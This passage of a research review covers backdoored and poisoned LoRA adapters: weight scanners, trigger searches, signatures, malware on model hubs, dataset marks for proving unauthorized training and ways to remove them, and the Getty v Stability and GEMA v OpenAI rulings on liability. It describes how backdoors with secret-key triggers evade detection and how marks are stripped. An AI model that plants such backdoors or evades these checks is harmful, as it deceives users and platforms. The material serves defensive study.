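Scanners do much better on language models. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarised each adapter in 20 numbers that describe the shape of its weight changes, and separated clean from poisoned adapters without error in three model families. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports perfect separation using even simpler measures of the size of the changes. Neither result shows that scanning would work as well for image adapters on a sharing site, which people train with very different settings and for very different purposes. PoisonLoRA may also be harder to detect because it closely imitates an existing adapter.

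*TokenScanner* (2026) checks image adapters for poisoning by examining how each one changes the network's response to every entry in the text encoder's dictionary. It needs clean adapters for comparison but no poisoned ones, which is useful because nobody has a collection of real poisoned adapters. Stable Diffusion's dictionary has only about 49,000 entries, so checking them all is feasible, but checking every two-word trigger would mean testing billions of combinations.

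A platform could also try to remove hidden behaviour without finding it first. Yu and colleagues' filter against memorized pictures might also weaken some backdoors, but they designed and tested it only against copying.

### Testing what an adapter draws

People who don't know the trigger can still search for it. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that tries short prompts and keeps those for which the adapter's pictures differ most from the base model's and vary least among themselves. After 200 rounds it had not found either planted word. For the adapter with the web address, it did find a meaningless prompt that produced fragments of text, one of which resembled the address. For the adapter with the brand, it found only pictures of people in casual clothes, which are much weaker evidence because generators often draw those.

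Each search took more than 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Testing every adapter from a typical month on Civitai this way would keep nearly 29,000 processors busy all the time. Such a search makes more sense for adapters that a weight scanner has flagged or that have become very popular.

Lyu and colleagues suggest a test that takes less work and looks for the side effects of MasqLoRA. It measures how similar "car" and "cool car" are in the base model, then repeats the measurement with the adapter loaded. A clean adapter changes the similarity slightly, while MasqLoRA reduces it sharply. An auditor would start by pairing the adapter's advertised subject with common adjectives, because an attacker who wants to reach ordinary users has to choose words they type. The researchers demonstrated the test on their own trigger and don't report its false alarm rate.

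A secret key can be any string, so a list of common words won't contain it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes the same weakness in behavioural tests of language models, which work only if some test inputs come close to the unknown trigger. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) tests a method for recovering hidden content without the trigger. For adapters that had learned the same identities, the average mismatch between the recovered and hidden content rose from 0.13 with readable names to 0.25 with meaningless strings, but stayed below the study's threshold of 0.3. This is encouraging, though content might be harder to recover from an adapter trained to conceal it.

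### Signatures, records and platform rules

Red Hat (2026), which sells a platform for running AI models, points out that people scan programs for viruses and sign the packages they deploy, but do neither for adapters. It demonstrated the danger by training a backdoored language-model adapter in about six minutes on a consumer graphics card.

A digital signature shows who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the publisher was honest. Signatures would still make it harder to pass off a poisoned copy as the original, and PoisonLoRA relies on such copies to attract users. Chen and colleagues also recommend keeping a record of which adapters went into each merged one. If someone later discovered a poisoned adapter, the platform could find the files made from it. Such records would be incomplete, because users can merge adapters on their own computers and upload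 the result as new work.

Platform rules against harmful content also apply to hidden functions, but moderators can enforce them only after someone has found the function. A platform has more control when it generates the pictures itself, because it can check each one. These checks should catch many sexual and bloody images, but a sports logo or a web address would probably pass as part of the picture. Once a user has downloaded the adapter, the platform can't check the pictures made with it.

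### Cases outside research

There seems to be no documented case outside research of an image adapter with a planted visual backdoor. The known incidents on model-sharing sites involve ordinary malware, which attacks the user's computer rather than altering the generated images. Ali (2026), *Malicious ML Model Report*, describes the closest case, a Hugging Face repository containing files named like LoRA weights. Opening them ran commands that searched the computer for sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but people could still download it when Ali reported it. heise online's *Hugging Face* reported an earlier case in which the security company ReversingLabs found models that let an attacker control the victim's computer remotely.

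A repository's popularity doesn't guarantee that it is safe either. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in one of the most popular repositories on Hugging Face, a copy of an OpenAI privacy tool. The attackers had copied the real tool's description almost word for word. The repository had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

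Malware of the kind Ali found depends on file formats that can contain program code. Many adapters now come in a format called safetensors, which prevents this by storing only numbers. Safetensors does not protect against poisoned adapters, because their hidden behaviour is in the numbers.

The lack of known cases is better evidence of rarity for some attacks than for others. If adapters that put brands under common words had spread widely, some users would probably have noticed the logos and complained. But an adapter with a secret key could circulate for years without ordinary users seeing what it can do.

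## Marked training images as evidence of unauthorized use

An owner of pictures can use the same mechanism to find out whether somebody trained a model on them. Before publishing the pictures, the owner adds a mark that people hardly notice. If the mark later appears in a suspect model's outputs, the model has probably learned it from those pictures. Models copy few of their training pictures, but this test works even if the model reproduces none of them. The owner needs only the outputs, so the test also works on a commercial service whose weights are secret.

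### A slight warp

*DIAGNOSIS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one behind SilentBadDiffusion) marks each picture by warping it slightly with a fixed function. To detect the warp, it trains an image classifier on the owner's original pictures and the warped versions. The two versions of a picture differ only in the warp, so the classifier learns to recognise it. The classifier also works on generated pictures, because these look much like the pictures the generator trained on.

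The owner can use two kinds of mark. For a mark that always appears, the owner warps every picture and leaves the captions unchanged, and the model learns to warp whatever it draws. For a mark that appears only with a trigger, the owner warps a fifth of the pictures and puts the meaningless word "tq" at the start of their captions, just as an attacker would to plant an ordinary backdoor.

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures of Pokémon, celebrities, birds and a dog. In each of nine setups, they trained 20 models on marked pictures and 20 on clean ones. The method classified all 360 models correctly. On average, the detector flagged 91.2% of the outputs from models trained on marked pictures and 5.1% of the outputs from models trained on clean ones.

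The two kinds of mark differ greatly when the owner marks only some of the pictures, as a test on the Pokémon set showed:

| Marked share of the training set | Outputs flagged, mark without trigger | Outputs flagged, mark with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 2% | 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 100% |
| 20% | 14% | 100% |
| 50% | 38% | 100% |
| 100% | 96% | not tested |

Yet in another test, the mark without a trigger exposed every model, although only a quarter of the training pictures came from the owner. The owner's pictures showed birds, and no other source supplied pictures of the same species. If the test prompts came from the owner's captions, as the method suggests, they named species that the model had learned mainly from marked pictures. An owner should therefore prompt for subjects that few other people have photographed or drawn.

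### How many flags are enough

The detector sometimes flags a clean picture, so one flag proves little. Wang and colleagues generate 50 pictures and conclude that the model trained on the marked set if

√(N − 1) × (a − b − 0.05) > t × √(a(1 − a))

N is the number of pictures, a is the share that the detector flags, and b is the share of unmarked real pictures that it flags by mistake. The 0.05 is a safety margin, and t, about 1.68 here, sets the accepted risk of a false accusation at 5%. If b is zero, seven flagged pictures out of 50 are enough to support an accusation.

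A simpler calculation gives a better idea of the strength of the evidence. Suppose that the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean outputs. The chance that it flags at least 8 of 50 is

P = Σ C(50, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to 50

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 50. The result is about 0.003. A clean model would typically produce two or three flags, and would produce eight or more only about 0.3% of the time. This doesn't mean that a model with eight flags has a 0.3% chance of being innocent. It means that an owner who tested 1,000 innocent models would wrongly accuse about three.

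The calculation depends on the 5% rate being accurate. Five flags among 100 clean outputs would suggest a rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. If it were 10%, a clean model would produce eight or more flags 12% of the time. In one set of DIAGNOSIS tests, the detector wrongly flagged 0% to 2% of real pictures but 5% of outputs from clean models. The safety margin in the formula only just covers this difference.

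The outputs also have to be independent. A clean model that happens to draw slightly wavy outlines could set off the detector repeatedly, so 50 of its pictures would not be 50 separate pieces of evidence. The best protection is to test many clean models. DIAGNOSIS cleared all 180 in the fine-tuning experiments, but even if those models were all independent, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 1.7%. A one-in-a-million probability based only on counting pictures therefore deserves some suspicion.

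Even a convincing result applies only to the marked pictures as a set. It suggests that the model trained on enough of them to learn the warp, but doesn't show which ones. An artist who sues over a single painting would need other evidence. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) met the same limit in *Membership is Ownership*, when testing whether someone had stolen a whole model. A model may reproduce one picture well because the picture is easy, so they count successes over a large private set and apply the same kind of binomial test.

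### Marks that a model learns more readily

The version of DIAGNOSIS with a trigger works poorly when a developer writes new captions. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested it on four datasets in *Towards Reliable Verification of Unauthorized Data Usage in Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, using captions from an automatic captioning program. The detector flagged 4% to 15% of the outputs, down from 92% to 100% with the owner's captions. The version without a trigger avoids this problem but needs a warp twice as strong, which people can see.

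Li and colleagues think that a pre-trained model does not learn marks unrelated to the subject it is learning. Their method, SIREN, therefore shapes the mark to lower the model's loss. On a picture of a dog, for example, the mark makes the picture a slightly better match for the word "dog" by the model's measure, so the model learns the mark as part of the dog's appearance.

SIREN scores 30 outputs from the suspect model and 30 from a model that the owner fine-tuned on the unmarked originals, then compares the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest difference between the shares of each set that fall below any given score. For a significance level of one in a billion, this difference has to be about 0.85. It would be enough, for example, if 27 of the suspect model's outputs but only one of the other model's scored below a certain value.

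SIREN detected the marked set at the one-in-a-billion level in nearly every test. It also succeeded on two commercial services, Replicate and Scenario, which trained models on the marked pictures using methods the researchers didn't know. When only 1% of the Pokémon set was marked, the detection rate was still 94%, but at a looser level of one in 10,000. The one-in-a-billion figure accounts for chance variation in the pictures sampled from the two models, but not for the possibility that two clean models differ for some other reason.

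Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralCanary*, tested these methods on a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, and added their own. The owner picks a secret picture and mixes a trace of it into every published one. Both pictures are first rewritten as sums of wave patterns, and then

X′ = (1 − αM)X + αMV

X stands for the published picture's patterns and V for those of the secret picture. M is 1 for the coarsest patterns and falls towards 0 for finer ones. With α at 0.02, at most 2% of any pattern comes from the secret picture. Neural networks tend to learn coarse patterns first, so they should pick up a mark there most easily. When Ho and colleagues put the same amount of change into fine patterns instead, the share of single outputs their detector caught fell by 17 percentage points on Pokémon and 89 on medical images. Marking a picture took 0.39 seconds on an ordinary processor.

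Their comparison also includes *EnTruth* (2024), a method that needs to alter only 0.5% of the data because it adds a few special pictures built around a repeated template. For each set-up, Ho and colleagues trained five models on marked data and five on clean data, and judged each by 30 outputs. Guessing would be right half the time. The first four columns give the accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the last is an average that includes the same tests on version 1.5:

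| Method | Ordinary training | Random changes to training pictures | New captions | Redrawn training pictures | Average, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAGNOSIS | 63.7% | 88.6% | 73.1% | 65.0% | 80.1% |
| SIREN | 100% | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 81.5% |
| EnTruth | 82.0% | 90.3% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| SpectralCanary | 100% | 58.5% | 100% | 100% | 94.8% |

SpectralCanary has the best average, but it is little better than guessing when the developer randomly alters the pictures during training, a common practice. Each set-up had only ten models, so small differences are not meaningful. The owner had also marked every picture in the training set, and Ho and colleagues do not claim that the mark would survive in a larger collection that included unmarked pictures. SIREN's result is more encouraging in this respect because only 1% of the pictures were marked, but it comes from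 an older generator.

### Guessing from unmarked pictures

*RECOVER*, a 2026 proposal for detection without marks, points out that marks can't help with pictures that are already online. Membership inference, which *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) developed for classifiers, needs no preparation. It looks for differences in how a model treats data it trained on and data it has never seen. For example, a generator usually predicts the noise in a training picture a little more accurately than the noise in an unseen one.

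The difference is small in large generators. Wang and colleagues cite a leading method that guessed correctly 66.1% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, even with access to the model's weights. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such tests often flag examples the model never saw because they closely resemble training examples. They imagine an auditor presenting a result to a judge or jury, and the accused company responding with a list of these mistakes.

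Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, raise a more basic objection that would apply even to a much better test. To convince a judge, the owner must show that the test rarely flags a model that wasn't trained on the picture. Measuring this false positive rate would require comparable models trained without the picture. An outsider can't train them without knowing the rest of the training data, and retraining a large generator would cost too much anyway.

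Owners might try to show that a model trained on their picture by comparing it with others that the model can't have trained on. Pictures published after the model's training may differ in subject or style, and the model might respond differently to them for that reason alone. Unpublished drafts are closer to the original, but publishing a work changes what else is on the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the rejected names, because so many other pages mention it.

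### Choosing the mark by lottery

Randomly chosen marks avoid the need for a comparison model. Suppose the owner prepares 1,000 possible marks, draws one by lottery and adds only that one to the pictures. Later the owner checks the suspect model's outputs for all 1,000 and ranks them by how strongly they appear. A model that has had no contact with the chosen mark can't favour it except by luck, so it will come first at most once in 1,000 times. For m possible marks and a place among the top k,

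false-positive rate ≤ k / m

This holds for any model. The outputs of a model that draws wavy outlines might resemble some of the marks, but the random draw is unlikely to have picked one of those. The owner doesn't need to know that the detector flags 5% of clean outputs, and the outputs don't have to be independent of each other.

The draw has to be fair, and the owner has to be able to prove that it came before the test. Otherwise they could look for the mark that ranks highest and say they had chosen it all along. Depositing a sealed record with a notary before publication would prevent this.

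The main SpectralCanary experiments used one fixed secret picture. An owner could instead choose the secret picture at random, but would need a detector for each candidate, and nobody yet knows whether all secret pictures work equally well. Zhang and colleagues also accept a third kind of evidence, in which the owner gets the model to reproduce the work. That can support a claim about a single picture, but only if the model has memorized it.

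### Removing the mark

A developer who suspects that a dataset contains marks can try to remove them. *Towards Dataset Copyright Evasion Attack against Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for marks with a trigger. Models learn the marked examples unusually fast, so the developer can pick them out during fine-tuning. The developer then identifies the trigger word in their captions and edits the finished model so that the word loses its effect.

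Gao and colleagues tested this attack on four kinds of mark and three datasets, with 20% of the pictures marked. On average, the attack reduced the share of pictures in which the trigger produced the mark from 92% to 3% in one dataset, from 98% to 1% in another and from 96% to 1% in the third. Image quality fell only slightly, as the similarity between generated and real pictures dropped by less than one percentage point on average in each dataset.

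The remaining 1% to 3% might still be somewhat useful to the owner. Three of the marks were whole pictures of cartoon cats, such as Hello Kitty, and a clean model would hardly ever draw one when asked for something unrelated. At a rate of 3%, 100 prompts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. However, an automatic classifier counted the successes, so some of the remaining ones may be misclassified.

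The attack needs a trigger to remove, and Gao and colleagues didn't try it on marks that always appear. They also tested only Stable Diffusion 1.4. Marks without a trigger seem harder to remove deliberately. Ho and colleagues tried three ways of erasing their mark without knowing the secret picture, and it disappeared only after the model's output had worsened by more than 25 FID points. After an attempt to remove SIREN's mark, people rated the output 2.2 out of 10, yet the detection rate was still 92% at a significance level of one in a million. Both teams assumed a developer who sets out to remove the mark, but in the table above, routine changes to the training pictures harmed SIREN more than these deliberate attempts did, and had no downside for the developer.

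### How an innocent developer's model can pick up a mark

A model can pick up a mark even if its developer took nothing from the owner. A fan may have reposted the pictures, or a company may have bought a collection from someone who had no right to sell it. The developer may have fine-tuned a base model that already contained the mark, or trained on another model's outputs, as in the experiments where logos passed to a second model. *Training Data Provenance Verification* describes a test that detects with over 99% accuracy whether a model was trained on a particular generator's pictures, so such training leaves clear traces even without a planted mark.

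The random draw rules out coincidence but does not rule out any of these routes. Zhang and colleagues require that publishing the mark not influence other training data. They suggest hiding a random string in a web page's code, where no reader would copy it, but a mark inside a picture is copied along with the picture.

Giving each recipient a differently marked copy would help narrow down the source of a leak. *Detecting Dataset Abuse in Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) lists this among the aims of a marking system. In *HMARK*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a mark that carries an eight-bit code, enough for 256 recipients. In tests on a face generator that takes no captions, their decoder read 95% of the bits correctly. If the errors were independent, it would read the whole code correctly in about two thirds of pictures, so an owner would have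 to combine many outputs. The code would identify the copy that leaked, but not necessarily the person who trained a model on it.

Ho and colleagues say that a positive result does not prove unauthorized use by itself, and that legal decisions should also rest on independent evidence. Download records could provide such evidence. A mark also can't show whether the developer had a licence. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that plaintiffs in existing lawsuits typically relied on getting the model to reproduce part of their work. The closest thing to a mark in actual litigation is probably Getty Images' visible watermark, which Getty used to deter copying rather than to test models.

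### Honest users of a marked dataset

Marking a dataset affects every model trained on it, including those trained with permission. When DIAGNOSIS warped every picture, the FID rose from 199 to 218, which suggests slightly worse output, although an FID based on 50 prompts is very unreliable. SIREN and SpectralCanary caused almost no measurable loss of quality. HMARK makes small changes to what a picture shows, such as a person's age or makeup, and a face generator trained on the marked pictures may well reproduce those changes.

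Ho and colleagues included medical images in their tests, but warn that measures such as FID don't establish that a mark is harmless for a particular task. In *HoneyImage*, Zhu, Han and Yang (2025) raise a similar concern about image classifiers, because many marks work by teaching the classifier to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appears.

Marking is technically a form of data poisoning, but Ho and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose. A poisoner wants the model to behave in a certain way, while an owner wants evidence with a known rate of false alarms. But someone who finds a strange pattern in a dataset can't see why it is there, so its effect on users seems a better way to tell marking from poisoning. Two of the marks that Gao and colleagues removed were triggered by the ordinary word "university", and one of these replaced the whole picture with Hello Kitty. Even if a company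 had permission to use the dataset, its customers would get Hello Kitty when they asked for a university, which is hard to distinguish from an attack.

Telling users about the mark would remove much of the objection. Ho and colleagues designed their mark so that the method can be public and only the secret picture and the detector need to stay private. An owner could therefore state in the licence that the collection contains a mark, and users could decide whether to accept it. The objection remains when someone secretly adds marked pictures to a dataset that other people maintain, because its users never agreed to the mark and won't know where it came from if it later triggers a false accusation.

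## Getty Images v Stability AI and GEMA v OpenAI: who answers for memorized output

In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on who is liable when a model reproduces its training data. The London case concerned Getty Images' watermarks in pictures from Stable Diffusion, and the Munich case concerned song lyrics in ChatGPT's output. Neither case involved poisoning, but if a stranger poisoned a developer's training data, the developer would face many of the same arguments.

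### What remained of Getty's case

In January 2023, Getty sued Stability AI, the British company that funded the first Stable Diffusion and developed the later versions. Getty claimed that Stability had copied millions of its photographs for training. Getty had dropped most of its case by the end of the trial in June 2025, as Joanna Smith explains in her judgment for the High Court of England and Wales, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

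Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It dropped its claim about generated pictures that copied its photographs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples, which already gave Getty most of what it could have won. A third claim, about Getty's rights in its database, depended on the other two.

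The court therefore never decided whether the training or any generated picture infringed copyright. In a follow-up High Court ruling in December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith dismissed the abandoned claims. She insisted that the order state how they had ended, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them.

### Why the weights were not an "infringing copy"

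One copyright claim survived. British law forbids importing or trading in an infringing copy of a work, such as a pirated DVD pressed abroad, if the trader knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. An imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights met this test. It said that making the weights in the UK would have infringed copyright, because training required copying the photographs, and that the weights entered the country when people there downloaded them. Getty accepted that the model stores no copies of its photographs.

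Smith rejected the claim, holding that the weights were not infringing copies, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Another law firm, Ward Hadaway, says this was because the model does not store or reproduce Getty's works. The weights are numbers that training on the photographs helped to set, whereas a pirated DVD contains the film itself.

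Getty's concession holds for most of its photographs but may not hold for every picture. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* describes recovering near-exact copies of about a hundred training pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and it is hard to argue that a model contains nothing of a picture it can reproduce that closely. An owner who could prove that a model had memorized a particular work would have a better argument than Getty, which was suing over millions of photographs at once.

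Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the question was new and important, and reasonable lawyers could disagree on it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. The court does not seem to have given judgment as of early December 2026.

### Watermarks that nobody asked for

Getty had more success with its trade mark claims. It owns the registered marks GETTY IMAGES and ISTOCK, the second for a picture library it bought in 2006. Both marks appear in a translucent grey banner across the pictures on its websites, but licensed copies don't have the banner.

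For each version of Stable Diffusion and each trademark, Getty had to show that at least one UK user had probably generated an image with a watermark showing that trademark. One such image was enough because Stability had not argued that a few cases would be too trivial to matter. But the evidence had to reflect how people actually use Stable Diffusion.

Getty's experiments were weak evidence of that. Its team used captions from its websites, ChatGPT's rewordings of them, and invented prompts containing phrases such as "news photo" or "vector art". Experts on both sides agreed that the results proved watermarks could appear, but not how often. Smith dismissed most of these prompts as contrived.

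Pictures that ordinary users had posted were more persuasive. One user of version 2.1 had asked for a "photo of two girls hugging", and another for a Japanese temple garden. A third person told Getty that one prompt produced the iStock watermark in well over half of the pictures. None of these examples came from the UK, but Smith saw no reason to think that the model behaved differently there. She concluded that at least one British user had probably seen the following watermarks:

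| Version of Stable Diffusion | Getty Images watermark | iStock watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4, through Stability's own services | Yes | Yes |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Yes | No |
| XL and 1.6 | No | No |

The last row probably reflects better filtering. Before XL's release, Stability's staff discussed delaying the launch because of the watermarks, and they removed watermarked pictures from the training data. One employee suspected that some had come from people copying Getty's pictures to Pinterest, in which case excluding Getty's own websites would not have been enough. Getty's watermark experiments produced no watermarks in 2,600 attempts with XL and 1.6. Its other tests produced four, from prompts that Smith considered unrealistic.

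Nobody established how common the watermarks were. Stability's tests, which used real users' prompts, found at most one watermarked picture among about 6,100 from version 2.1. But if one picture in 10,000 had a watermark, a test that size would more likely than not find none. People had reportedly made 170 million pictures on DreamStudio, Stability's image-generation website, by October 2022, and at the same rate 17,000 of them would have watermarks. Stability held 243 million pictures from DreamStudio that could have settled the question, but Getty did not pursue them after Stability's lawyers objected to the cost.

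To decide whether the watermarks infringed the trade marks, Smith examined three pictures in detail, two with an iStock watermark and one with Getty's. She found that a significant proportion of users would probably be confused. Some would think Getty had supplied the picture, and others, who knew how such models work, might assume Getty had licensed its photographs for training. Stability had therefore infringed the iStock mark with the 1.x versions it offered through its own services, and the Getty Images mark with version 2.1.

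These findings don't automatically extend to other watermarks from the same versions, because each watermark comes out differently and a grey smear with a few unreadable letters may not infringe. Smith refused Stability permission to appeal the trade mark findings. By then Stability had retired all the versions concerned.

### Who controls what comes out

Stability argued that the user makes the picture, because the model is a tool that responds to the user's prompt. It relied on rulings by the European Union's highest court that using a trade mark requires active behaviour and direct or indirect control over the act. Under those rulings, Google does not itself use a mark when it lets an advertiser choose it as a search keyword, and Amazon does not use one merely by storing a seller's perfume.

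Smith found that Stability had both. It had offered the model to the public and, from version 2.0 onwards, trained it from scratch and chosen the data and filters. She accepted that a detailed prompt gives the user some control, but not over what the model learned. Farid, Getty's technical expert, pointed out that a model never trained on pictures of dogs won't produce one, however often a user asks.

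Stability's argument was especially weak for watermarks. Stability itself said that no user wants a watermark, because it spoils the picture, so users can hardly be the ones who control whether it appears. Smith concluded that only Stability had any meaningful control over it. Stability's terms told users they were responsible for their pictures, but she held that this would not change who had control, even if users read and remembered the terms.

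Smith's reasoning does not make a developer responsible for everything its model generates. She distinguished watermarks from pornographic and violent pictures, which users may ask for deliberately. She also distinguished Stability from the research group CompVis, which had published versions 1.1 to 1.4 of the model on GitHub and Hugging Face. Stability had supplied the computing power, announced the release and linked to the files, but she held that this did not make it directly liable for the release on CompVis's pages. Getty had chosen not to argue that the two were jointly liable. Stability was responsible, however, for pictures that the same models generated through its own services.

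### Song lyrics inside a language model

GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, with web search turned off. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the answers reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word, though with some changes.

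The court's official German text appears as LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). According to its headnotes, the court reasoned in three steps:

1. Comparing the original lyrics with the answers to simple prompts can show that the model has memorized them.
2. Memorized lyrics are physically fixed in the model, and a prompt can make them perceptible again.
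3. Under German law, that is enough for a reproduction, even if nobody can point to a separate stored file and the lyrics are spread across the model's parameters.

PwC's *LG München* reports that the court found the lyrics too long and complex for the model's output to match them by coincidence. The court also considered it irrelevant that the model holds the lyrics only as probabilities. German law permits some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied this exception to copies made while preparing the training data, but not to the training itself.

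On this view, the model infringes copyright before anyone types a prompt, and each answer that contains the lyrics is a further infringement. The court held OpenAI responsible for the answers too, because the operator of a model controls what it produces. Control can pass to a user who provokes an infringing answer, but simple prompts do not count as provocation. Some of GEMA's tests used customised chatbots whose instructions described them as experts able to reproduce every song's lyrics in full. The court apparently did not regard these instructions as provocation either.

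The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and their answers, disclose the related revenue, and pay damages. It rejected a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personal rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

OpenAI has appealed to Munich's Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026), which also reports that Regional Court Munich I had just ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a music generator, over six songs. That judgment was not yet final either.

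The OpenAI case concerned text, in which copying is easier to prove than in pictures. A court can compare two sets of lyrics and count the matching words. With a generated picture, it has to judge whether the picture is close enough to the original, and even researchers disagree on where to draw that line. But the court's definition of a reproduction is not limited to text, so it could apply to a picture that someone can reliably get out of an image generator.

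An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such opinions do not bind the court, and this one also concerns text.

### Where London and Munich differ

| Question | London | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model a copy? | No; both sides accepted that it stores no photographs | Yes, of the nine lyrics it memorized |
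| Who makes the output? | The developer, at least for a watermark no user wants | The operator, unless the user provokes the output |
| Does intention matter? | Not for the watermarks, but importing an infringing copy requires knowledge or reason to know | Not for the order to stop, but damages require at least negligence |

The answers to the first question conflict less than they seem. GEMA proved that the model had memorized each of the nine works, while Getty accepted that the model contained none of its photographs. The courts also applied different laws. A British court might still reject the Munich court's reasoning, but Smith did not have to consider it on comparable facts.

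The courts largely agree on when a user is responsible for a model's output. Both considered what the user was trying to get, and neither accepted that typing a prompt is enough.

Good intentions did little to protect either company in court. Stability didn't want the watermarks and had tried to filter them out before training version 2.0, yet version 2.1 still infringed Getty's mark. The Munich court noted that researchers had found no complete way to prevent memorized output, but still ordered OpenAI to stop.

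### If a stranger planted the data

Neither court considered a poisoned model, so we can only infer how their reasoning would apply to one. Suppose an outside attacker makes an image generator memorize someone else's copyrighted picture. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the model would contain a copy because the picture is fixed in the weights and a prompt can reproduce it, regardless of who put it in the training data. The developer could probably avoid damages if it had checked the data properly and the attack was too well hidden to find. It would still have to stop using the model or remove the picture from it, which may require retraining.

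Responsibility for the generated picture would depend on the prompt. If "a photo of a cat" produces the protected picture, the user did not provoke it, and both courts' reasoning suggests that the company running the model is responsible. The answer is less clear for SilentBadDiffusion, the attack that hides a picture in pieces, because its trigger is a prompt that lists the picture's main elements. A developer could argue that anyone who types such a prompt is trying to get that picture. Someone who types a secret key into a poisoned adapter has provoked the output even more clearly. SilentBadDiffusion's detailed prompt also makes memorization harder to prove, because it supplies part of the picture. GEMA's lawyers supplied only a song's title, so the lyrics had to come from the model.

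A developer in London whose model was poisoned might rely on another EU ruling that Smith discussed. A former Mercedes-Benz dealer had tried to remove online advertisements that still described it as authorised. The court held that the dealer was not responsible for advertisements that others published on their own initiative or kept online against the dealer's instructions. The developer could say that the poisoner also acted alone and against the developer's wishes. The comparison is imperfect because those advertisements were on other people's websites, while a poisoned generator produces the logo in the developer's own service, from data the developer chose.

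The developer's better argument is that it had less control than Stability. Getty's watermark was visible on millions of pictures, and Stability knew about it. In the *Silent Branding Attack* experiments, people who inspected the training pictures hardly ever noticed the planted logos, even after a warning. A judge might therefore be less willing to find that the developer controlled whether the logos appeared. But the user would have no control over that either, and Smith asked whether Stability had used the mark, not whether it was to blame.

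A planted logo might also fail to infringe because viewers would not take it as a sign of who supplied the image. At the trial, a Getty witness agreed that a photograph of an Intel sign on Getty's website would not make visitors think they were dealing with Intel. Smith accepted this but found the watermarks different, because they appear across a picture in the way photo agencies mark their own work. A logo on a backpack or coffee cup is more like the Intel sign. If the brand had planted its own logo, the claim would fail because infringement requires use without the owner's consent.

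Anyone suing over a backdoor would also have trouble finding good evidence. Smith gave little weight to images generated from contrived prompts, so a high success rate with the attacker's trigger would not show that ordinary users had seen the logo. An attack with no trigger, or with a common word as its trigger, would leave much better evidence.

The findings about CompVis are the most useful guide to liability for a poisoned adapter. A developer that neither made nor published the adapter would probably not be directly liable for what the adapter adds to the base model on a user's own computer. A platform that runs the adapter in its own image service is in a weaker position, because it resembles Stability, which was held responsible for the pictures that CompVis's models generated on DreamStudio.

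## When the copyright owner planted the images: how an infringement claim would fare

Wang and colleagues assumed that an owner who planted pieces of a picture with SilentBadDiffusion would probably win a lawsuit, given clear proof of unauthorized reproduction. Under US law, it would be hard to show that the reproduction was unauthorized, because this owner wanted the developer to copy the pieces. No US court seems to have decided such a case, so any answer has to come from the Copyright Act and rulings on similar conduct.

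Suppose an artist plants pieces of their own painting of a lighthouse keeper with a yellow coat and a brass lantern, and a company trains an image generator on them. The artist then tries prompts until the generator produces the painting, and sues the company.

### What the artist has to prove

Ownership is usually easy to prove. The artist has to register a US work before suing. To claim statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, the artist generally has to register before the infringement begins. Someone who plans the infringement can register in time. But copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Half of Wang and colleagues' targets were images made with Midjourney, so their owner may have no copyright to enforce.

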